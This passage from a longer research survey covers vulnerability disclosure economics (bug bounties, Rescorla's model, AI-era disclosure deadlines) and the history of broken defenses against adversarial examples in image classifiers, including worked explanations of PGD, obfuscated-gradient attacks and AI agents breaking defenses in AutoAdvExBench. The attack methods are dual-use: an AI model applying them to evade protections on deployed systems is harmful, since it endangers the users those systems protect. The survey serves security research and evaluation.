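Publishing a flaw before a patch exists can harm users in the meantime. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's study of 473 exploited flaws. They found that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the problem more urgently. Because the study covered only exploited flaws, it can't show how often early publication does no harm.

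Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe one step of an attack that needs several. Anyone able to supply the missing steps could probably find another flaw without help. This is a reasonable defense of publishing the difficult flaws that Project Zero specializes in, but not of publishing a flaw that an attacker can exploit with a single line of text.

### What companies get from bounties

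A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Netscape, which made an early web browser, pioneered the idea in 1995. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared three years of bounties for two later browsers:

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
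| Average bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the program | 28% | 24% |

SecurityWeek reports that bounties cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 a day for one developer. Few developers could find a flaw in Chrome every two days for three years, so the bounties were a bargain for the companies. Most hunters who earned anything received only one reward, and bounty hunting usually paid less than a full-time job. Running a program also costs more than the bounties themselves, because somebody has to read the reports, including the worthless ones.

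Larger rewards attract better reports. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in one of its programs, where they had barely changed since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied 957 flaws that 487 researchers reported to that program in 2023 and 2024, and compared it with two Google programs whose rewards had not changed. Reports of high-value flaws increased. The additional reports came from both experienced hunters who had turned to more valuable targets and skilled newcomers. Other large companies did not raise their rewards at the same time, so part of Google's gain may have come at their expense.

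Companies pay for vulnerability reports to prevent attacks, but the number of flaws found measures that only indirectly. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analyzed 25,358 reports about Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 about Firefox. Outsiders tended to find different kinds of flaws from the companies' own staff, which suggests that bounties uncover flaws a larger staff would miss. But the researchers could identify only 55 flaws, fewer than one in 500, that attackers had used. Honest researchers may have found the rest first, or attackers might never have found most of them, in which case much of the money bought little protection.

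### When reporting a flaw does more harm than good

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which circulated in early 2004 and appeared in a journal the next year, turned the second possibility into a general argument against looking for flaws. Rescorla considered what happens if a researcher who has found a flaw keeps quiet.

Let *C_pub* be the harm attackers do after publication to people who haven't installed the patch. Reporting the flaw brings about this harm, because publication (or the patch itself) tells every attacker where to look. Let *p_r* be the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw independently. That attacker would first use it in secret, doing additional harm *C_priv*. Eventually somebody would notice, the maker would publish a patch, and *C_pub* would follow as before. Reporting therefore reduces the expected harm only if

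*p_r* × (*C_priv* + *C_pub*) > *C_pub*

Suppose that attackers would break into 200 phones while the video flaw was secret and another 1,000 after its publication, because many owners install updates late. If the chance of rediscovery is 10%, keeping quiet leads to 0.1 × 1,200 = 120 break-ins on average. Reporting the flaw leads to 1,000, so the researcher should keep quiet. The answer changes if owners install updates faster:

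| How fast owners update | Break-ins after publication | Chance of rediscovery needed to justify reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 1,000 | 83% |
| Fairly fast | 200 | 50% |
| Nearly all at once | 20 | 9% |

In the last row, a 10% chance is just enough. Keeping quiet leads to 22 break-ins on average and reporting leads to 20.

Rescorla made several assumptions in favor of reporting, including that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker. Even if an attacker is certain to find the flaw eventually, leaving it unreported delays the harm. At a discount rate of 3% a year, and with flaws found as slowly as he estimated, the delayed harm counts as only 89% of the same harm now. An attacker's discovery would then have to cause 12% more harm than a researcher's to make reporting worthwhile, or 52% more at a discount rate of 12%. Rescorla thought even a 12% difference in harm was unlikely,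 because attacks soon reveal a flaw and most of the harm comes after publication in either case.

His argument covers only the routine publication of new flaws of familiar kinds, and he thought research into new kinds of flaw might well be worthwhile. He also left out the possibility that embarrassment makes companies write safer software, saying nobody had good data on it. This omission is serious because Tomlinson's followers expect most of the benefit to come from embarrassment, as it did when the Air Force broke into Multics.

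### Whether flaws run out

Finding flaws could still be worthwhile over time if each repair left noticeably fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla looked for this effect in ICAT, a US government index of flaws. He followed four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, from their release and found no clear decline in the rate of flaw discovery for any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them and found a clear decline only for 1999. The rate did decline when he pooled all 1,391 flaws, with half of them found within about 2.8 years, but the pooled data exaggerate the decline because people had not yet had time to find the flaws in recent programs that take longer to discover.

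These results would fit Ranum's complaint that heavily attacked products never run out of flaws, but they would also fit a slow decline hidden by messy data. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used cleaner data to distinguish between these explanations. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were unusually careful about security, and traced each flaw to the version that had introduced it. Over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, 62% of the reported flaws came from code that predated the study period, and this code still made up 61% of the system at the end. Tracking it separately let them see whether its flaws were running out, without counting flaws introduced later.

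Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that reports of the old flaws were becoming less frequent, but people took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. These results answer Rescorla's doubt about whether finding flaws improves software at all, but they don't show that the improvement outweighs the harm to people who install patches late.

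### Whether attackers find the same flaws

Rescorla's condition depends most on the chance of rediscovery, which he thought was close to zero for most flaws. Some readers disputed this estimate from the start, including Cramer (2004) on Bugtraq. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote on a cryptography mailing list that he had learned from long experience to expect others to find the same flaws he did. In reply, Rescorla (2004) accepted that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

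Atefi and colleagues later measured rediscovery by counting flaws that more than one person had reported. In the versions of Chromium and Firefox that most people use, other hunters rediscovered about 9% of flaws. In versions still in testing, they rediscovered 4% in Chromium and 12% in Firefox. Rediscoveries were most common in the first days after the original report, which suggests that some flaws are easy enough to find that several people come across them at about the same time, though others can stay hidden for years.

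In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied about 200 zero-day exploits (attacks on unreported flaws) from a private collection. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. The average exploit in the collection remained usable for 6.9 years.

Neither figure is quite the *p_r* in Rescorla's condition. Atefi and colleagues counted only rediscoveries by honest hunters, since attackers don't file reports, and the count usually ended within a few months, when the company fixed the flaw. The chance of rediscovery over the whole life of an unrepaired flaw must be higher. The flaws in RAND's collection may have been unusually hard to find, since their owners had presumably kept the ones they expected to last.

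If *p_r* is between 5.7% and 12%, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only when the harm after publication is less than about 6% to 14% of the harm from secret attacks. A browser that updates itself within days could meet this standard, but a home router that its owner never updates probably could not, so Rescorla's critics are right about some products but not others. Rescorla recommended faster patching, and automatic updates have since weakened his argument considerably.

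### AI finds more flaws, and more false ones

By 2025, AI models could write vulnerability reports faster than people could check them. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He complained about a flood of reports that sounded expert but described nonexistent flaws, and in January 2026 he ended curl's bug bounty to remove the incentive to submit them.

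A false report takes almost no effort to send. If one report in 20 is real and each takes two hours to check, a project spends 40 hours checking reports for each real flaw, before anyone starts fixing it. Companies like Google can pay people to do this work, but a volunteer project may have only a few people who understand the code well enough.

AI was also producing good reports. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find dozens of real defects in curl, most of them minor. By April 2026 Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it did not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped, but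 that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Glasswing resembles coordinated disclosure, except that Anthropic gave defenders early access to a tool for finding flaws rather than the details of one flaw.

The security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks that AI has made the 90-day disclosure deadline obsolete. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports his view that a finder can no longer assume that nobody else has spotted the flaw. Other researchers and criminals who give similar models the same code may well find the same flaw, in which case a long period of secrecy protects fewer people. Some mailing lists for open-source security already permit at most 14 days of secrecy (Dahlman, 2026).

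Under Rescorla's condition, AI favors reporting by making rediscovery more likely, but it also increases the harm after publication by helping attackers work out a flaw from its patch. For phones whose owners update almost at once, if the chance of rediscovery rises from 10% to 50% and faster attackers break into 60 phones after publication instead of 20, keeping quiet leads to 130 break-ins on average and reporting leads to 60. Reporting used to be barely worthwhile for these phones and is now clearly better. For phones with slow updates, reporting is still worse, leading to 1,000 break-ins compared with 600 for keeping quiet, even if attackers do no more harm than before. AI has therefore made fast patching more valuable than when Rescorla recommended it.

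Two episodes in 2026 show how little time defenders may now get. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, two Linux flaws that let an ordinary user of a computer take full control of it. The details became public before patches were widely available. In October, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites.

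By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. The PHP case suggests that a short delay can be survivable if the fix is nearly ready and the owners of large sites take the warning seriously. Small sites may fare worse because they may have nobody on duty to limit access or install an emergency patch.

### Who pays for the repairs

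AI has made flaws much easier to find, so repairing them has become the slower step, at least for some software makers. On August 25, 2026, Project Zero reported 14 flaws in Apple's image software. Ten weeks later, with almost three weeks left before the deadline, Apple had fixed four of them. Developers also have to test each fix, because in open-source projects about 7% of security fixes don't completely close the hole and nearly 5% cause another problem.

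AI can do some of this work as well. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 68%. They repaired a larger share of the flaws they found than systems had in the semifinal a year earlier. But a contest judge can accept any patch that passes the tests, while people who work on real software have to maintain the patch for years and will usually want to understand it first.

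Bounties do little for volunteer maintainers, because the money goes to whoever finds the flaw. Nick Wellnhofer, the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading data files, announced in June 2025 that he would stop keeping reported flaws secret and would treat them like any other bug. Later that year, volunteers who maintain the video software FFmpeg objected when Google's AI system Big Sleep reported a flaw in their decoder for a video game from the 1990s. They thought a company that used their software and could afford to search it for flaws should also send patches or money. Google's Project Zero says it often suggests patches and works with developers on fixes. Disclosure deadlines put useful pressure on a company that has neglected its customers, but they may lead a volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere to give up the project.

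OpenSSL is an encouraging example of how funding can improve security. Before Heartbleed, it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although much of the internet depended on it. After the flaw made headlines in 2014, large technology companies began paying for OpenSSL's upkeep. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many changes per month, had simplified the code considerably, and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. These discoveries raised the number of known flaws even as OpenSSL's security was improving.

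Even a rich company can be slow to fix flaws in its own products. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's list contained six flaws that had passed the deadline without a fix. Five were in Google's Android and Pixel products, and two of those had gone unfixed since March 17.

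## Adversarial examples: the defenses broken from 2017 to 2020

In 2013 two groups of researchers showed that a neural network can misclassify a picture after changes too small for people to notice. A picture changed on purpose to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example. Software companies can usually fix a reported flaw, but nobody has fully fixed this one in image classifiers in more than a decade.

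Researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses against adversarial examples. In three rounds of attacks between 2017 and 2020, other researchers broke nearly all of those they tested. Nicholas Carlini, who had earlier helped show the limits of control-flow integrity, took part in all three. The exception was adversarial training, which the best current defenses still use, though it is less clear whether it protects anyone outside a laboratory.

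### A small change within a fixed limit

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three brightness values from 0 to 255, so a computer processes it as a list of 3,072 numbers.

Let *x* be a picture, *y* its correct label and *f* the classifier. The attacker looks for a change *δ* that satisfies two conditions:

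*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y* and ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

The symbol ‖*δ*‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single number in the list. The usual limit *ε* for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so a brightness of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Some researchers instead limit the overall distance between the two pictures or the number of pixels that change. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried.

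Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Moving every number up or down by 8 at random typically shifts the total by about 4, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who knows the multipliers can choose the directions so that every change shifts the total the same way, by 246 altogether. Neural networks are more complicated, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they behave in a largely linear way, like this classifier.

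An attacker can't try every change, because 17 possible values for each number give about 10^3,780 pictures. Most attackers follow the gradient instead. The network's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient shows how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each number. The standard test, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses this information repeatedly:

1. Start at a random point within the limit.
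2. Calculate the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every number by a small fixed amount, such as 2, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any number that has gone past the limit back to it, and return to step 2.

A brightness that starts at 100 and rises by 2 each round reaches 108 after four rounds and stays there. PGD can fail to find an adversarial example even if one exists, so a failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the gradient gave the attack a useful direction.

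### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD to build a defense. They described the goal as a contest between the attacker, who picks the worst change *δ*, and the trainer, who picks the network's weights *θ*:

min over *θ* of the average, over all pictures, of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

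Here *L* is the loss. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of training pictures with PGD and adjusts the network to label the attacked versions correctly. The trainer then attacks the next batch using the adjusted network. A better attack therefore gives a better defense, which is rarely true of ordinary software.

The method would fail if PGD often missed changes that raised the loss much more. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places but reached almost the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients would do much better. They also wrote of a guarantee, but they had experimental evidence rather than a proof, so adversarial training is a heuristic defense.

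On CIFAR-10, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. It got 56.1% right against an attack that takes a single large step and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory". They published their code and invited other researchers to attack the network.

### Ten detectors

Classifying adversarial examples correctly was so hard that some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a detector exists, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows the method but not the detector's learned parameters.

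Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. The designers had mostly tested them with weak attacks. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, while also rejecting 28% of non-adversarial images.

An attacker who knew how the detectors worked could evade all ten. One detector, for handwritten digits, gave the network an eleventh possible answer, "adversarial", and trained it to give that answer for attacks. It caught 98.5% of attacks by attackers unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the protected network directly, treating the eleventh answer as one more to avoid. They succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average than an unprotected network required. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little,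 and two helped only on simple data.

Another detector relied on a real statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the pictures. The digits sit in the middle of a black square, so the border is almost always completely black, while typical attacks brighten it slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border. An attacker could also evade this detector on digits by leaving the border unchanged.

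Some attacks took more than one attempt. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked a detector that adds randomness to the network, it still detected 60% of their adversarial images, and they had to design a different attack. If the detector's designers had run only the first attack, they could easily have reported a success.

### Obfuscated gradients

In 2018 many designers were testing their defenses with PGD or similar attacks and reporting good results. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine non-certified defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers said they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the defense. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they stopped the gradient from leading to adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. Athalye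 and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

They found three kinds of obfuscated gradient, each with its own remedy:

| Kind | Cause | How to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step such as rounding has no useful slope | Replace the step with a smooth one when calculating the gradient |
| Stochastic | The defense changes the picture or the network at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
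| Vanishing or exploding | The gradient shrinks or grows at every stage of a long calculation | Rewrite the problem to avoid the long calculation |

A one-pixel picture can show how shattering works. The pixel's brightness is 102, and the attacker may change it by up to 8. The defense rounds the brightness to the nearest multiple of 10, giving 100. The network then calculates the score 106 − (rounded brightness) and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Before the attack, the score is 6, so the network answers "cat".

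PGD computes how the score would change if a pixel were slightly brighter. Raising the brightness from 102 to 102.1 still gives 100 after rounding, so the score doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged. A designer who saw the attack fail might conclude that the network was robust.

The attacker can keep the real rounding when calculating the score but pretend, only when calculating the gradient, that rounding leaves the brightness unchanged. The score now appears to fall by 1 for each extra unit of brightness, so the attacker makes the pixel brighter, 2 units at a time:

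| Step | Brightness | After rounding | Score | Answer | True gradient | Gradient the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 100 | 6 | Cat | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 104 | 100 | 6 | Cat | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 106 | 110 | −4 | Not cat | | |

The attack succeeds after a change of 4, half the limit. The substitute gradient is slightly wrong, but it points the right way because rounding never changes the brightness much. The final picture fools the real system, even with rounding. Athalye and colleagues named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

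Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, did something similar to every pixel. With ten levels, it turns a brightness of 0.66 (on a scale from 0 to 1) into the code 1111110000. Other defenses used randomness to obscure the gradient. One resized each picture at random and surrounded it with a random amount of blank space, which gives 12,528 possible versions. Athalye and colleagues needed only a sample of these versions at each step of their attack, although the defense's designers had thought that attacking so many would be computationally impossible. PixelDefend used a long chain of calculations to replace each picture with a similar but more probable one. If each stage of such a chain halves the gradient, less than one part in 10^30 remains after 100 stages.

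The new attacks reduced accuracy a great deal (the input transformations and the random resizing were for larger photographs than CIFAR-10's):

| Defense | Accuracy in its designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as compression | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
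| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

By contrast, Athalye and colleagues could not refute the results Mądry's team had reported for adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy under attack. The 30% in the table is especially damaging because it means that adding thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

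In the designers' own tests, pictures made to fool a different network cut their network's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the defense cut it only to 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the second attack must have been weak. Athalye and colleagues listed other signs of a weak attack, such as a random search that succeeds where PGD fails, or an attack that still fails when it may change the picture without limit.

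### Thirteen defenses whose designers had tried to break them

The obvious remedy was for designers to try adaptive attacks on their own defenses. Almost none did in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and most did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they chose from three leading conferences. They reported that nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) is more exact and counts three papers without one.

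Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they did not drop any that proved hard to break. If one in five comparable defenses were sound, a random choice of thirteen would include at least one sound defense about 95% of the time.

One defense kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Its designers meant this to make the loss jump with tiny changes to the image, so that the gradient would be useless to an attacker. They reported 50% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the current image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, adversarial training worked better without the added defense.

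Another defense added random noise to a picture and rejected the picture if the network's scores changed too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, even with noise added. The defense caught none of the altered pictures.

Some failures came from details of the code. One defense applied an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel in exact mathematics. On a computer, the two steps made the gradient unstable, and removing them was enough to break the defense. Another defense gave answers that varied randomly, and it misclassified 5% to 10% of ordinary pictures on any single try, so an attacker could keep submitting the same picture. At 10% per try, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 tries is 88%.

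A defense that used adversarially trained detectors seemed so well designed and tested that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. Its designers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool every detector at once, but an attacker needs to fool only one. An attack aimed at a single detector reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in another. Both versions were less robust than the original tests had indicated, but they still offered some protection.

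Tramèr and colleagues used no new techniques in these attacks. Many designers had tested their defenses by copying an attack that broke an earlier one, without asking what would break their own. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. They concluded that no automatic tool could replace an attack designed by hand for each defense. They showed their results to the designers before publishing, and twelve of the thirteen teams replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

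### Why broken defenses kept appearing

Carlini thought the third round was the most worrying because its defenses failed in the same way as earlier ones. Several papers argued at length that their defenses did not rely on obfuscated gradients when they did. He blamed the difficulty of testing, the shortage of expert reviewers, and researchers' incentives.

Someone who has spent six months on a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, because breaking it would leave nothing to publish. A strong attack also takes a long time to develop, and reviewers did not insist on one. Carlini did not accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose.

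He estimated that each major machine learning conference received between 50 and 100 of these defenses. Suppose a conference receives 75, each paper gets three reviewers, and half the reviewers can't judge whether an attack was strong enough. Then about one paper in eight, or nine in all, will have no reviewer who can. Some of those nine will probably be accepted, even if the experts reject every weak paper they review.

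Reviewers also tended to reject papers that made modest claims. Carlini knew of good papers on defenses for restricted threat models that conferences would not accept. He thought a paper had to report high accuracy against every sort of attacker to be accepted, and that any paper that did so was almost certainly wrong. This resembles Sethumadhavan's complaint about Rev. B, who accepts nothing less than complete protection. In machine learning, however, the standard favored defense papers that overstated their results instead of keeping defense papers out.

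Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers don't usually consider breaking one defense enough for a paper. An attack paper normally has to break eight, ten or thirteen together, or reveal a new kind of failure. A defense that nobody includes in such a batch may never be seriously tested. Carlini and colleagues count just over thirty published defenses that later work had broken, while their search of ten years of papers found 1,652 that seemed to be about defending against adversarial examples. The larger number includes some false matches and many variations on adversarial training, but experts have probably never attacked the defenses in most of these papers.

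This complicates Zhang's argument that AI security should reward defense research more. Researchers in this area had enough reason to publish defenses, but much less reason to find out whether they worked. More credit for defense papers could have led to even more broken defenses unless researchers also got credit for careful testing.

### Better tests and slower progress

The attacks improved how researchers test defenses. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, including improved versions of PGD and one attack that doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack misses some weaknesses; of the four defenses that both they and Tramèr's team examined, it only partly broke two that Tramèr's team broke completely. But it made the most common mistakes much harder to repeat, and a 2026 defense paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification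 and Attenuation*, describes it as widely considered the most reliable test. That paper reports an improvement of about five percentage points for one network, far less than designers were reporting in 2018.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers the figure if someone finds a better attack. MeanSparse would have ranked first on CIFAR-10 with 75.28%. An attack that replaces MeanSparse's non-smooth step with a smooth one, as in the rounding example, lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, which put it second. In 2018 the higher figure might have stood until someone published a paper on the better attack.

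The leaderboard shows steady but slowing progress at the 8/255 limit:

| Year | Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 among models listed up to then |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The first figure is for adversarial training as Mądry's team introduced it, so years of stronger attacks have lowered the team's original result by less than two points. An ordinary network scores zero. The ten highest-ranked models all use some form of adversarial training too.

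The 2024 model was still first on the leaderboard in mid-2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% at a 2025 conference, but its model is not listed there. Even at that level, an attacker can cause a mistake on one picture in four, in a collection where the best ordinary classifiers get almost every unaltered picture right.

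Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) with a model trained on 300 million artificial images. They estimated that robust accuracy under the same approach would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about a billion times as much computing as their record did, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. More computing alone would therefore not solve the problem, though better methods could change the estimate.

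Some researchers kept making the old mistakes. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading security conferences, accepted a defense called Sabre without insisting on better tests. Carlini found an error in its designers' test code, and correcting a single line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to zero. The designers changed the defense, and he broke the new version by changing one more line.

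### Letting AI agents do the breaking

If too few experts are available to test defenses, AI might do some of the work. In 2023 Carlini broke another published defense, AI-Guardian, by telling GPT-4 what to do and having it write all the attack code.

AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents can break defenses without such guidance. Carlini and colleagues tried to collect working code for 211 defenses. Most of it would not run even after a few hours of effort, often because it needed outdated software, and they got 51 usable versions from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified versions from a course that teaches people to break defenses. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy below half its normal level.

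In March 2025 an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 of the exercises but had the best result on the real code, where it broke 11 of 51 defenses. It mainly had difficulty with the software, getting only 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the form an attack needs and calculating gradients for 22 of them. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. No model that faced obfuscated gradients correctly worked out how to get around them.

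These scores are now a poor guide to what AI can do. By July 2026 a later Claude model was discovering new attacks on ciphers, and current agents are far better at working with unfamiliar code. Tramèr and colleagues were probably right that a fixed program can't design a new attack for every defense, but an agent can read the defense first. The 2025 agents cost a few dollars per defense, and at that price a conference could test every submission before deciding whether to accept it. That would help with the shortage of reviewers, and designers would no longer have to be the harshest critics of their own defenses.

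### Whether real attackers play by these rules

Critics have long objected that the contest had little to do with security. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, questioned its rules, under which an attacker receives a picture and may change it only imperceptibly. They struggled to find a realistic situation in which an attacker would face this restriction. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A spammer can write any message that sells the product, even if it looks different from earlier ones.

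An attacker who may choose any picture can also look for one that the model already gets wrong. The record model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered pictures, so such an attacker needs about 16 tries on average. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones and uses an ordinary CIFAR-10 reference model with 99.44% accuracy. Finding a mistake by that model would take about 179 tries, so the robust model is easier to attack this way. *VanillaBench* also finds that adversarial training substantially lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, even when the robust and ordinary models have the same architecture.

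The small-change rule does not always preserve what a picture looks like to people. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about one attacked picture in ten no longer looks like its original class. The leaderboard counts a model as wrong if it agrees with people on these pictures, so the best possible score is about 90%. A score of 73.71% is roughly four-fifths of that maximum. The human study was small, so the exact share of changed pictures is uncertain.

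Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked in industry, made a related argument in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022). They described a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The pages that got past it used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping the company's logo. Security staff who see this every day have little reason to prioritize defenses against PGD.

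If most attackers are like this, some of the defenses broken in 2017 might have been useful. The detector with the eleventh answer caught nearly every attack on digits by someone who didn't know it was there. It did much worse on photographs, for which its designers had never recommended it. To catch 70% of attacks, it had to reject 40% of harmless pictures. If 10 pictures in 1,000 were attacks, it would stop 7 of them and turn away 396 harmless ones, so no company could use it to screen photographs, even against careless attackers.

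Researchers who defend work on the small-change problem can answer that it was always meant as a first step. Mądry and colleagues described resistance to well-defined attacks as a stepping stone, and recognized that better measures of similarity were needed. If nobody can protect a classifier of tiny photographs against changes that people can't see, protecting one against attackers with fewer restrictions is unlikely to be easier. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that a solution would protect anybody. Networks trained to resist one kind of small change often gain only limited protection against other kinds.

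There is little public evidence that companies use adversarial training to keep attackers out. Most organizations that Microsoft researchers interviewed in 2020 lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems. Tramèr and colleagues believed that no deployed system relied on any of the thirteen defenses they broke, which would mean that the defenses weren't protecting any users and that breaking them put none at risk. The clearest practical benefit of adversarial training has been better accuracy on ordinary images. In 2019, Google researchers found that a modified form of it made image classifiers better at recognizing unaltered photographs, and they released the improved models.

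The computing that adversarial training requires is another obstacle to its adoption. In the usual setup for CIFAR-10, each step takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary training step. A company that adopted it would pay more for a model that usually makes more mistakes on its customers' images, to defend against an attack that its real adversaries may never have tried.

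## Certified robustness: guarantees too weak for deployment

After attackers had broken one heuristic defense after another, some researchers looked for defenses they could prove robust. A certified classifier returns a class and a radius, with a proof that no change to the image smaller than the radius can alter the class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, described the aim as escaping a "cat-and-mouse game". The main proofs have held up, but the radii are small, and certified models make more mistakes on ordinary images than unprotected ones. The strongest certificates also take minutes to compute, and there is little sign that anyone relies on them outside research.

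Many certificates limit the ℓ2 distance between the original picture and the altered one. With brightness values on a scale from 0 to 1, this distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one value by 0.3 and another by 0.4 gives a distance of 0.5. A distance of 1 is enough to change one value by the full 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee covering at least that radius.

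### Guarantees from inside the network

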